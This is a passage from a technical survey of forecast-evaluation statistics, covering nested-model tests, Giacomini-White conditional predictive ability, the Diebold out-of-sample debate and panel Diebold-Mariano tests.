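where the sign is that of $m$. The first term is standard normal. The second is never positive and equals half of $\sqrt{P/R}$ times the absolute value of another standard normal variable. The statistic therefore has a mean of about −0.4 when $P = R$.

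The larger model cannot be less accurate than the smaller one at the pseudo-true parameters, so researchers reject equal accuracy only for large positive values of the statistic. In this example, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has a size of about 2.5 per cent. With ten irrelevant predictors, the average shift is about −1.5 and the test almost never rejects. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, found the same problem in 48 sets of simulations with rolling and recursive estimation. At a nominal level of 10 per cent, the median size was below 1 per cent, and a test that rejects so rarely will also miss many useful predictors.

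### The distributions of Clark and McCracken

Under the null, the average differential goes to zero faster than usual, but the sum of the differentials settles into a stable distribution. Clark and McCracken worked out this distribution in a series of papers from 2001 onwards. One of their statistics is

$$\text{MSE-}F = \frac{\sum_t d_t}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the larger model's mean squared error. With recursive estimation and one-step forecasts whose error variance does not depend on the predictors, it converges to

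$$2\int_\lambda^1 \frac{W(r)'dW(r)}{r} - \int_\lambda^1 \frac{W(r)'W(r)}{r^2}\,dr, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+\pi}.$$

Here $W$ is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk, with one component for each of the $q$ additional predictors. The increments $dW$ correspond to new forecast errors, and $W(r)/r$ corresponds to the estimation error at point $r$ in the record. The first integral captures how past errors affect later estimates. The second is the accuracy lost by estimating unnecessary coefficients, and it grows with $q$.

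For a long time researchers had to simulate critical values from these integrals. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that the limit has the same distribution as

$$\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,(X_1 - X_2) + q\ln\lambda,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent chi-squared variables with $q$ degrees of freedom. With two additional predictors and $P = R$, the 5 per cent critical value is about 1.87. For 100 forecasts, the small model's mean squared error therefore has to be about 1.9 per cent above the larger model's to reject. The distribution is centred at −1.39, and under the null the larger model has the lower error in only about 19 per cent of samples.

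Hansen and Timmermann also found that MSE-$F$ is approximately the difference between two Wald statistics, plus a constant. A Wald statistic is the usual statistic for testing whether a set of regression coefficients is zero. The first uses the full sample, and the second only the first $R$ observations. Subtracting the second discards evidence, so the out-of-sample test has less power against nonzero coefficients than the full-sample Wald test. Starting the forecasts after three quarters of the sample, rather than one quarter, reduces power as much as discarding 42 per cent of the data.

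If the error variance changes with the predictors, or the forecasts are for several periods ahead, the distribution generally depends on unknown features of the data. Clark and McCracken proved that a bootstrap, which simulates critical values from the data, works in these cases. For one-step forecasts, the researcher fits both models to the full sample and keeps the small model's fitted values and the larger model's residuals. She multiplies each residual by an independent standard normal draw and adds the product to the small model's fitted value. This creates an artificial history in which the additional predictors are useless but the errors are as variable as in the data. She repeats the forecasting exercise on many such histories and rejects the null if the actual statistic exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated ones. For longer horizons, she first fits a moving average to the residuals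 so that the artificial errors are correlated over time, as real ones would be.

### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West proposed a simpler solution. If $\hat y_{1t}$ and $\hat y_{2t}$ are the small and the larger model's forecasts of $y_t$, then

$$e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2 = -2e_{1t}(\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t}) - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2.$$

Under the null, the small model's error should be roughly uncorrelated with the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term can never be positive, and it is what pushes the statistic downwards. Clark and West add it back:

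$$\tilde d_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2\right].$$

The researcher regresses $\tilde d_t$ on a constant and rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level if the $t$-statistic exceeds 1.645. For multi-step forecasts she needs a HAC standard error. In the example with the constant $m$, the adjusted differential is $2my_t$, so the statistic becomes $\pm\sqrt{P}\,\bar y$, which is standard normal.

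With rolling or recursive estimation, the limiting distribution is usually not normal. Clark and West justify the normal thresholds with tables that Clark and McCracken had computed for one-step forecasts with constant error variance, covering up to 20 additional predictors and values of $P/R$ up to 20. A threshold of 1.282 gives a size between 5 and 10 per cent in all 400 recursive cases and in 396 of the 400 rolling ones, and a size slightly above 10 per cent in the other four. Clark and West emphasize that they observed this pattern numerically and have not proved it. In their simulations, which agree with the tables, the median size was about 8 per cent at the 10 per cent level and about 4 per cent at the 5 per cent level. A bootstrap came closer, with a size of 9 to 10 per cent at the 10 per cent level, so the normal thresholds are only slightly less accurate.

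The test can reject in favour of the larger model even when that model's forecasts were worse. Suppose the small model has a mean squared error of 1.00 and the larger one 1.01, and that the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.04. The larger model's adjusted error is then 0.97, so the test may reject. This can happen because it tests whether the additional predictors would help at the pseudo-true parameters, not at the estimates. Such a rejection is therefore not a reason to use the larger model to forecast next month.

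### Comparing errors over different periods

Pitarakis avoids the zero variance by averaging the two models' squared errors over different stretches of the evaluation period. If he uses the first $\lambda_1 P$ errors of the small model and the first $\lambda_2 P$ errors of the larger one, the difference between the two averages, multiplied by $\sqrt{P}$, has a variance under the null of approximately

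$$\sigma_u^2\,\frac{|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|}{\lambda_1\lambda_2},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is now the long-run variance of the squared errors. The variance is positive whenever the two shares differ, and the statistic has an ordinary normal limit. It also remains valid if the error variance changes with the predictors or the predictors are close to having a unit root.

The new variance comes from errors that enter one average and not the other, so it contains no information about which model is better. With shares of 1 and 0.9 it is 0.11 times $\sigma_u^2$, and with shares of 1 and 0.5 it equals $\sigma_u^2$. Pitarakis therefore recommends shares close to 1, which gave good power and size in his simulations. But as the shares get closer to each other, the test comes closer to the original problem.

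Later work applies similar ideas to other settings. *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) splits the small model's errors into two unequal parts and combines their averages. An equal split would bring back the ordinary average and the zero variance. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) covers forecasts several periods ahead, and *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* (2025) covers predictors that are estimated common factors.

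### Models that may overlap

Two models can also become identical when neither is nested in the other. In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Overlapping Models*, Clark and McCracken (2011) give the example of predicting stock returns with the dividend yield in one model and the earnings-price ratio in the other. The models are equally accurate if both predictors are useful to the same degree, and West's normal limit then applies. They are also equally accurate if both predictors are useless, but then both models reduce to the same constant and the variance is zero. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy includes both cases, so it does not determine which distribution is correct.

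Clark and McCracken adapt a two-step procedure that Vuong proposed in 1989 for comparing how well models fit. The researcher first tests whether the loss differentials have zero variance at the pseudo-true parameters, using bootstrapped critical values. If this test rejects, she applies the usual test of equal accuracy with normal critical values; otherwise, she does not reject equal accuracy. The procedure's size is at most the larger of the two steps' levels, and in simulations it rejected a true null too rarely.

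They show that one step is enough if $P/R$ goes to zero, because the limiting distribution is then normal whether or not the models overlap. They state that the same holds under the fixed scheme for any $P/R$. The nested example above contradicts this, because it is a special case of overlapping models with fixed estimation and its statistic has a mean of −0.4 when $P = R$.

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid the first step by adding artificial noise. They draw independent standard normal variables $\varepsilon_t$ and compute

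$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\sum_t d_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\sum_t \varepsilon_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2}},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is the usual HAC estimate and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. If the models do not overlap, $\hat\omega^2$ stays positive and the noise becomes negligible. If they do overlap, the real differentials vanish faster than the noise, and what remains is a ratio of artificial terms that is standard normal by construction. The same critical values therefore work in both cases and in those between them, where the models are almost identical. The result requires matching loss functions for estimation and evaluation, or a $P/R$ that goes to zero.

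A larger $\eta$ controls the test's size better when the models overlap but reduces its power when they do not. Corradi and colleagues derive a rule for choosing $\eta$ from the data that balances the two effects. In their simulations, the test's size was close to its nominal level, while the unadjusted Diebold-Mariano test rejected too rarely when the models overlapped and too often when they did not.

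The disadvantage is that the result can depend on the artificial draws. If the models are identical at the pseudo-true parameters, 5 per cent of researchers using the same data but different draws will reject equal accuracy and 95 per cent will not. Corradi and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could repeat the test with several sets of draws and reject equal accuracy only if every repetition rejects it. With three sets, the probability of rejecting when the models overlap falls from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, but the test becomes less able to detect small differences between nearly identical models.

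## Testing forecasting methods, and the dispute over comparing models

West's null hypothesis concerns the accuracy that two models would have at their pseudo-true parameters, but a forecaster has only estimates of those parameters. Giacomini and White therefore made estimation error part of what they test. They let the number of forecasts grow but keep the length of the estimation window bounded, so estimation error never vanishes.

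### A true model that forecasts worse

Suppose a predictor $x_t$ explains about 1 per cent of the variance of monthly stock returns:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \beta = 0.1,$$

where $x_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal noise. The small model always predicts zero. The larger model, which is true, estimates $\beta$ by least squares from the last $R$ months. The small model has an expected squared error of $1 + \beta^2 = 1.01$, and the larger one has $1 + 1/(R-2)$, where the second term comes from estimating the coefficient. The table shows the expected loss differential, with the small model as forecast 1, so a positive number favours the larger model.

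| Estimation window | Error of small model | Error of larger model | Differential at true $\beta$ (West) | Differential at estimated $\beta$ (Giacomini and White) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 1.010 | 1.017 | 0.010 | −0.007 |
| 102 months | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 240 months | 1.010 | 1.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

West's null is false whatever the length of the estimation window. Giacomini and White's null is true only at 102 months. The false model forecasts better with a shorter window, and the other model forecasts better with a longer one. An economist who wants to know whether $x_t$ has any bearing on returns should test West's null, while an investor who re-estimates the model every month from five years of data should test Giacomini and White's and is better off with the false model.

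The bounded window also means that each loss differential depends only on the latest outcome and the $R$ observations before it, so dependence fades in the differentials if it fades in the data. Because the estimates keep fluctuating, a small model and a larger one that nests it keep producing different forecasts, and the variance that vanishes in West's theory stays positive. The argument doesn't require the estimates to converge, so, as Giacomini and White point out, the test covers Bayesian and nonparametric methods, which West's theory excludes.

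Their 2003 draft includes such an application. They forecast eight US macroeconomic series from a data set of 146 variables in three ways: by selecting a few predictors step by step, by summarizing the predictors in a few common factors, and by shrinking the coefficients with a Bayesian prior. The Bayesian method appeared best for the four measures of real activity, but they could not distinguish any of the three methods from a simple autoregression for the four price indexes.

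Giacomini and White also dropped the assumption of stationarity. The relation between this month's data and next month's is unlikely to be the same as it was twenty years ago, because statistical agencies change their definitions, governments change trade rules, and technology advances. Giacomini and White's test allows the distribution of the data to change in such ways, though it does not allow unit roots. But the approach excludes recursive estimation, and a result for one window length need not hold for another.

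### Predicting which forecast will be more accurate

Two methods can be equally accurate on average although one is reliably better in recessions. Giacomini and White's main null hypothesis rules this out. It states that

$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = 0$$

in every period, where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available at time $t$. In other words, nobody can predict today which of the two forecasts will turn out to be more accurate.

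To test this, the researcher chooses $q$ instruments $z_t$, which are variables known at time $t$ that might predict the loss differential. A constant and the latest loss differential are a common choice. If the null is true, the products $Z_{t+1} = z_t d_{t+1}$ have mean zero. For one-step forecasts the test statistic is

$$W = P\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z, \qquad \hat\Omega = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}',$$

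where $\bar Z$ is the average of the products. In large samples $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom under the null. The formula contains no autocovariances, because the null makes each product unpredictable from the earlier ones. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, the researcher has to add autocovariances up to lag $h-1$.

Suppose a forecaster has issued 100 one-step forecasts, 20 of them in recessions. The loss differential averages 0.8 in recessions and −0.2 at other times, with a variance of 1 in both. The overall average is then exactly zero, and so is the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Now take as instruments an indicator for recessions and another for all other periods. The two never equal 1 at the same time, so $\hat\Omega$ is diagonal and the statistic splits into two parts:

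$$W = \frac{20 \times 0.8^2}{1 + 0.8^2} + \frac{80 \times 0.2^2}{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 7.8 + 3.1 = 10.9.$$

The 5 per cent threshold for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. Giacomini and White suggest using such a result to choose between the methods. The researcher regresses past differentials on the instruments, predicts the next differential from their current values, and picks the method with the lower predicted loss. In the example, the researcher would use forecast 2 in recessions and forecast 1 otherwise.

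The choice of instruments determines what the test can detect. With only a constant, it would have missed the pattern in the example. Adding useless instruments also weakens the test. Eight of them would raise $W$ by about 8 on average, to 18.9, but they would also raise the threshold to 18.3, turning a clear rejection into a borderline one.

### One estimate behind every forecast

Giacomini and White meant their theory to cover the fixed scheme too, which uses a single estimate for every forecast. Diebold claimed more broadly that the statistic is asymptotically normal whenever the loss differential is covariance stationary. In *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020), McCracken refuted both claims with an example in which the null of equal expected loss is true but the statistic diverges with probability one. He had worked through an example of this kind in a 2019 working paper,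 *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*.

Let $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal noise. Forecast 1 is always zero. Forecast 2 is always $\bar y_R$, the average of the first $R$ outcomes. Their expected squared errors are $1 + \mu^2$ and $1 + 1/R$, which are equal if $\mu = 1/\sqrt{R}$. Now write the estimate as $\bar y_R = \mu + g/\sqrt{R}$, where $g$ is a standard normal draw that represents the luck of the first sample. The loss differential is

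$$d_{t+1} = 2\bar y_R\,\varepsilon_{t+1} + \frac{1-g^2}{R}.$$

The last term has mean zero over all possible first samples, but in any one history it is the same number in every period. As in the earlier example, a single random draw shifts every differential, but here the draw also affects the size of the noise. The differentials have mean zero, constant variance, and a covariance of $2/R^2$ at every distance in time, so they satisfy all of Diebold's conditions. But their average over time converges to $(1-g^2)/R$ instead of zero.

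Dividing the average by its usual standard error, which is about $2|\bar y_R|/\sqrt{P}$, gives

$$DM \approx \pm\left[Z + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{P}{R}}\,(1-g)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $g$. The second term grows without limit as forecasts accumulate. For $R = 25$, the formula implies that a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the true null 37 per cent of the time with 175 forecasts and 70 per cent of the time with 1,000. McCracken's simulations gave 39 and 70 per cent. The table shows his rejection rates for one-step forecasts, in per cent, along with those for a rolling window.

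| Scheme and window | $P=25$ | $P=75$ | $P=175$ | $P=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $R=25$ | 15 | 24 | 39 | 70 |
| Fixed, $R=175$ | 9 | 10 | 12 | 34 |
| Rolling, $R=25$ | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rolling, $R=175$ | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misapplied a lemma about mixing. The lemma covers functions of a fixed number of consecutive recent observations. Under the fixed scheme, each loss differential depends on only $R+1$ observations, but $R$ of them are the same for every forecast, so they are further in the past each time.

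An assumption about the loss differentials alone could still be enough if it includes weak dependence over time. But here too the differentials look like uncorrelated noise around a constant level, and only someone who knew that all the forecasts were based on a single estimate would have reason to worry.

The test is still valid for a null hypothesis about the expected differential given the first sample, because the differentials are independent once $\bar y_R$ is known. Forecast 2 is then a constant, which predicts better than a forecast of zero if $g$ lies between −1 and 1. This null suits Diebold's view that the test compares forecasts, but not a researcher who wants to judge the method, since the method could have produced a different constant.

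### Dependence under rolling and growing windows

A rolling window avoids the divergence because the estimation error changes as the window moves, and after $R$ periods the window contains entirely new observations. Until then, successive estimates share data, so even one-step forecasts have loss differentials that are correlated up to lag $R-1$. Diebold and Mariano's stopping rule would include no autocovariances for these forecasts. With a window of 175 months, the test would have to allow for 174 autocovariances, which is hard with a record of ordinary length.

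In McCracken's simulations this did little harm to one-step tests, but it can do much more when the data are skewed. In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) compared a ten-period rolling average with a forecast of zero, using extremely skewed outcomes for which the two had equal expected loss. With 200 forecasts, a 5 per cent test without autocovariances rejected equal accuracy 45 per cent of the time, and one with Newey-West standard errors did so 38 per cent of the time. With 20,000 forecasts, the Newey-West test still rejected it 22 per cent of the time.

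Zhu and Timmermann recommend dividing the record into a few blocks, averaging the differentials in each, and applying an ordinary $t$-test to the block averages. With two blocks, the size in these two cases was 9 and 6 per cent. But the 5 per cent threshold for a $t$-test on two numbers is 12.7, so the test rejects only if the same forecast is more accurate in both halves of the record and the larger average exceeds the smaller by less than about 17 per cent. The true expected differential has to be nearly nine standard errors from zero for an even chance of rejecting, compared with about two for the usual test. Using more blocks would lower the threshold but shorten each block, and the blocks have to be long enough to be nearly independent.

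Letting the window grow does not solve the problem. Zhu and Timmermann compared two forecasts of outcomes with mean zero: the average of all past outcomes and $1/\sqrt{t}$. The two forecasts have equal expected squared error in every period, but successive averages are so similar that the test statistic does not have its usual normal limit. In large samples, the test without autocovariances rejects the true null 16 per cent of the time if forecasting starts halfway through the sample, and 23 per cent if it starts after a tenth of the sample. McCracken mentions his 2015 test with Clark, which allows for growing windows when the null is equal finite-sample accuracy on average.

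### Whether the conditional null can be true

Zhu and Timmermann's main criticism concerns the conditional null. Under squared loss, the differential between two forecasts $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ factors into

$$d_{t+1} = (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)(\hat y_1 + \hat y_2 - 2y_{t+1}).$$

Both forecasts are known at time $t$. If they differ, the expected differential is therefore zero only if

$$E[y_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = \frac{\hat y_1 + \hat y_2}{2}.$$

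The best possible forecast has to lie exactly halfway between the two in every period. If it were closer to one, that one would have the lower expected loss.

Estimated forecasts almost never satisfy this. In the stock return example, the forecasts are zero and $\hat\beta_t x_t$, so the estimate $\hat\beta_t$ would have to be exactly twice the true coefficient every month. With a window of 102 months, the two methods are equally accurate on average, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. The larger model has the lower expected loss only when the estimate lies between 0 and 0.2. An investor could exploit this without knowing the true coefficient, because an unusually large estimate is probably an overestimate.

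The problem extends beyond estimation error. If both forecasts use only the last $R$ observations, then so does their midpoint, and the expected outcome must not depend on anything older. Zhu and Timmermann note that this excludes moving-average processes and many models with unobserved components, in which the whole past affects the expected outcome.

Giacomini and White had already stated the halfway condition in their 2003 draft and used it to generate artificial data. They fitted two forecasts to US inflation, then created an outcome equal to the midpoint of the forecasts plus noise. Because the forecasts and the outcome came from different series, this method did not address whether the condition can hold when a model is estimated from the same series it forecasts.

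McCracken answered that question in a second working paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020). One of his examples compares a forecast of zero with the average of the last $R$ outcomes. The outcome follows an autoregression with $R$ lags and a coefficient of $1/(2R)$ on each, so its expected value is always half of that average. The null holds only if the forecaster's window length equals the number of lags in the process. McCracken calls his examples strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data.

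He also gives an example that involves no models. If Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan forecast inflation equally well in this conditional sense, expected inflation is always midway between their forecasts. If the same holds for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must issue identical forecasts. Equal accuracy on average implies neither result, and all three banks could achieve it with different forecasts.

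Low power weakens the case for testing a null that is almost certainly false. When McCracken made the null false by changing the forecaster's window, the test with a constant as its only instrument generally rejected it well under 25 per cent of the time with 175 forecasts or fewer. A failure to reject is therefore very weak evidence that relative accuracy is unpredictable.

Zhu and Timmermann propose testing the halfway condition directly by checking whether anything predicts the error of the midpoint forecast. They applied the test to two forecasts of US monthly inflation, one from a constant and one from an autoregression, both estimated over ten-year rolling windows. With the midpoint's previous error as the instrument, their statistic was 4.56, which is highly significant, while Giacomini and White's was 1.45. Their test has greater power, but a significant result shows only that the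 midpoint can be improved, not which of the two forecasts is better.

The criticism is less convincing for a weaker null hypothesis. Giacomini and White allow the null to condition on only part of what the forecaster knows. If it conditions only on whether the economy is in recession, the null is that the two methods are equally accurate in recessions and equally accurate outside them, which could well be true. However, other information may then predict the loss differentials, so they can be autocorrelated. The simple formula for $\hat\Omega$ relies on the stronger null, so the researcher needs a HAC estimator even for one-step forecasts. Rejecting either null is still useful because it identifies variables that helped predict which method would do better.

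### Diebold's case for the full sample

Diebold objects to comparing models by simulated forecasts, whether with West's test or a later one, because splitting the sample wastes data.

The classical test of whether $x_t$ belongs in a regression with normal errors is the $F$ test, which compares how well the models with and without $x_t$ fit the whole sample. Diebold calls it the uniformly most powerful test, although with several additional predictors that is true only among tests that treat all directions of departure from the null alike. Bayesian comparison also uses every observation, since it weighs models by how probable each makes the data as a whole. The standard likelihood-based tests use the full sample too, and in large samples they have the greatest possible power against small departures from the null. Hansen and Timmermann proved that, for nested regressions, an out-of-sample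 test has less power than the corresponding full-sample Wald test, which supports Diebold's claim about the power of full-sample tests.

The usual defence of splitting the sample is that a model with many parameters fits the data too well. Diebold replies that a penalty can correct for this. For regressions with normal errors, $k$ parameters and $T$ observations, the two best-known criteria multiply the in-sample mean squared error by a factor that increases with $k$:

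$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/T}\,\text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC} = T^{k/T}\,\text{MSE}.$$

The researcher picks the model with the lowest value of the Akaike criterion (AIC) or the Schwarz criterion (SIC). With 100 observations, an extra parameter has to reduce the mean squared error by about 2 per cent to lower the AIC and by about 4.5 per cent to lower the SIC. In large samples, the SIC selects the true model if it is among the candidates, and the AIC selects the best approximation if it is not. Diebold considers the AIC's property more valuable because the true model is never among the candidates. Vuong's method is a significance test of whether two models approximate the truth equally well.

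Choosing the model with the lowest out-of-sample error and choosing by the Schwarz criterion both find the true model given enough data, but the Schwarz criterion takes less work and probably gives better results in small samples. Splitting the sample also lets a researcher cheat by trying several split points and reporting the best.

Diebold leaves one role for simulated forecasts: showing how models performed in particular historical episodes. They might show, for instance, that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Even then, he insists, researchers should use the data as first published, not as later revised, though few do. The abstract is slightly milder in the version published in 2015, where out-of-sample analysis "remains useful" for this purpose, than in the 2012 version, where it "may be useful".

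### The replies

In their *Comment* on Diebold's article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defend out-of-sample tests mainly as protection against data mining. Suppose the errors have variance 1 and a researcher adds $k$ useless predictors. On average, these reduce the sum of squared errors by $k$ in the estimation sample and increase it by $k$ in a fresh sample of the same design. This difference of $2k$ is the reason for the Akaike penalty, and it also puts useless predictors at a disadvantage in out-of-sample comparisons.

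Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who has $K$ useless predictors, tries every model with exactly $k$ of them, and reports the best. They counted how often that model beat the true model by more than the 5 per cent critical value for a single model. In-sample, the rate rose above 70 per cent for every $k$ from 1 to 4 when $K$ reached 25. Out of sample, with $k = 4$, the rate reached 5 per cent only when $K$ reached 20, which meant trying 4,845 models.

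The out-of-sample test offers this protection largely because it rarely rejects. With a single useless predictor, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 0.6 per cent instead of 5. A test that strict also has low power, so it will miss many useful predictors. Someone who knew that a colleague had tried 25 predictors could get similar protection from the full sample by testing at the 0.2 per cent level. But readers seldom know how many models a researcher tried, and an out-of-sample comparison offers some protection without that information. In a December 2013 blog post, Diebold described the finding that split-sample comparisons seem harder to trick as "potentially a very big deal".

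Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge two ways to lose the protection. First, the Clark-West adjustment removes most of the larger models' handicap by compensating them for their estimation error. Second, searching over points at which to split the sample can more than quadruple the rejection rate of a 5 per cent test.

Their second argument is that relations between economic variables change. Suppose a predictor had a coefficient of 0.2 for 300 months and a coefficient of zero for the next 300, with errors of variance 1. A regression on all 600 months would give an estimate of about 0.1 with a $t$-statistic of about 2.4, and the Akaike criterion would retain the predictor. Yet a forecaster who used that estimate today would do worse than one who ignored the predictor. Simulated forecasts would show the model with the predictor ahead in the first half and behind in the second. This would be visible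 in the path of the loss differentials but not in their average, which would be close to zero if the forecasts used five-year rolling windows. Full-sample tests for structural breaks could also detect the change, though Diebold concedes that comparing models under structural change is an open problem.

Misspecification originally motivated Giacomini and White. The $F$ test and the Bayesian comparison assume that one of the models is true, as Diebold notes. The Akaike criterion and Vuong's test do not, but they rank models by likelihood, which amounts to ranking them by squared error when errors are normal. A shop that loses more from running short than from overstocking needs to rank models by its own loss. The penalties also depend on the number of parameters, which is unclear for a method that selects predictors step by step or shrinks their coefficients. A comparison of simulated forecasts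 needs only the forecasts and the loss.

Giacomini and White partly agree with Diebold. They see little reason to prefer an out-of-sample test when the data are stationary and the question is about population parameters, and they cite Inoue and Kilian's finding that such a test throws away information. Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample comparisons as a way to answer a different question, how accurately a method would have forecast with only the data available at each date. A full-sample criterion measures this only indirectly. In the stock return example, the Akaike criterion evaluates a model estimated on all 600 months of data. The extra coefficient may be worth including in that model but not when the model is estimated on only the last 60 months.

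Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. They warn that good out-of-sample forecasts are more likely to be due to luck if the model fits poorly in sample.

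## Panels of forecasts without a model of the dependence between units

Every comparison so far has used a single series of loss differentials. A comparison of two institutions' growth forecasts for 100 countries has 100 such series. Pooling them can raise the test's power when each record is short, but it helps less if the differentials of different countries move together. They often do, because a financial crisis causes forecast errors for many countries in the same year.

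### What common shocks do to the standard error

Suppose a panel has loss differentials $d_{it}$ for $n = 100$ countries over $T = 20$ years. Each differential has a variance of 1. Any two countries' differentials have a correlation of 0.2 in the same year, and differentials from different years are uncorrelated. The average over all countries in year $t$, written $\bar d_t$, then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_t) = \frac{1 + (n-1)\times 0.2}{n} = \frac{1 + 19.8}{100} = 0.208.$$

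The pooled mean over all countries and years has variance $0.208/20 = 0.0104$ and a standard error of about 0.102. A researcher who treated the 2,000 differentials as independent would use a standard error of $\sqrt{1/2000} \approx 0.022$. This is too small by a factor of 4.6, and a test that used it at the 5 per cent level would reject a true null 67 per cent of the time.

A correlation of 0.2 has such a large effect because there are so many pairs of countries. In the variance of a year's total, the 100 countries' variances contribute 100, while the covariances of the 4,950 pairs, each counted twice, contribute 1,980. The table shows what happens as the number of countries changes.

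| Countries | Correct standard error | Standard error assuming independence | False rejections at the 5% level, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 89% |

Adding countries makes the mistake worse and hardly improves the true precision. The standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.2/20} = 0.1$ however many countries there are, but doubling the record to 40 years would lower it to 0.072.

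### The pooled test

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, propose a test that estimates this standard error correctly without any assumption about how the countries are related. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential, averaged over all units and periods, is zero. One forecast may still be better for some countries or in some years, as long as the differences cancel on average. Like Diebold and Mariano, they take the forecasts as given and do not account for estimation error.

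The researcher first averages the differentials across units in each period, then applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting series:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{it}, \qquad DM_{\text{panel}} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \bar d_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is a HAC estimate of the long-run variance of $\bar d_t$. Viselli (2024), in *Forecast evaluation in panel data*, credits an earlier panel version of the Diebold-Mariano test to Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith in 2009. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, include the same statistic among their tests and trace its variance estimator to work by Driscoll and Kraay in 1998.

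The sample variance of the yearly averages already contains the covariance of every pair of countries. If $\bar d_i$ is country $i$'s average over time and $\bar d$ is the pooled mean, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\bar d_t - \bar d)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (d_{it}-\bar d_i)(d_{jt}-\bar d_j)\right].$$

Twenty years of data are far too few to estimate 4,950 covariances separately, but the test uses only their average. The Diebold-Mariano test handles the correlation between two forecasters' losses in the same way.

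The central limit theorem then applies along the time dimension alone, so weak dependence over time is enough. The researcher does not have to specify how common factors enter. Qu and colleagues point out that even someone who believes in such factors would have to decide whether they drive the forecast errors or the loss differentials, and whether they do so linearly. These choices, they note, could affect the test result.

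However, the test has only $T$ observations, so all the problems of short records apply again. If the countries really are independent, a test that uses this independence can be more powerful, as Akgun and colleagues note. With 20 uncorrelated and roughly normal yearly averages, the loss of power is small, since the critical value rises only from 1.96 to 2.09. The loss is larger when the researcher must also estimate autocovariances from those 20 averages.

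Averaging can also reveal autocorrelation that is hard to detect in the individual series. Suppose each differential is the sum of independent noise with variance 1 and a common component with variance 0.05 and an autocorrelation of 0.9. A single country's differentials have a first autocorrelation of $0.045/1.05 \approx 0.04$, which is easy to miss. In the average over 100 countries, the noise has a variance of 0.01, and the first autocorrelation is $0.045/0.06 = 0.75$. The pooled test may then reject too often, as Coroneo and Iacone found for single series with strong persistence. The check for autocorrelation should therefore use the average, even if each country's differentials show little of it.

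The 2023 version also has a small error in the Newey-West weights, which it gives as $1 - j/J$ for negative lags $j$ as well as positive ones. They should be $1 - |j|/J$. If someone programs the test with the printed weights, the terms in $j$ cancel, which leaves an unweighted sum of autocovariances that can be negative.

### Does the number of units have to stay fixed?

Qu and colleagues say that their theorem allows arbitrary dependence between units, but its moment condition restricts that dependence if $n$ grows. They state the condition for the scaled average

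$$R_t = \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_t$$

and require $E|R_t|^r$ to stay bounded for some $r > 2$. The scaling suits independent units, for which the variance of $\bar d_t$ shrinks like $1/n$ and that of $R_t$ stays constant. In the invented panel, however, the variance of $R_t$ is $1 + 0.2(n-1)$. It is 20.8 with 100 countries and 200.8 with 1,000, and it has no upper limit.

If $n$ is fixed, the variance of $R_t$ is just a number, and the theorem requires only a long record. Treating $n$ as fixed is natural when the units are countries, since their number does not grow to infinity.

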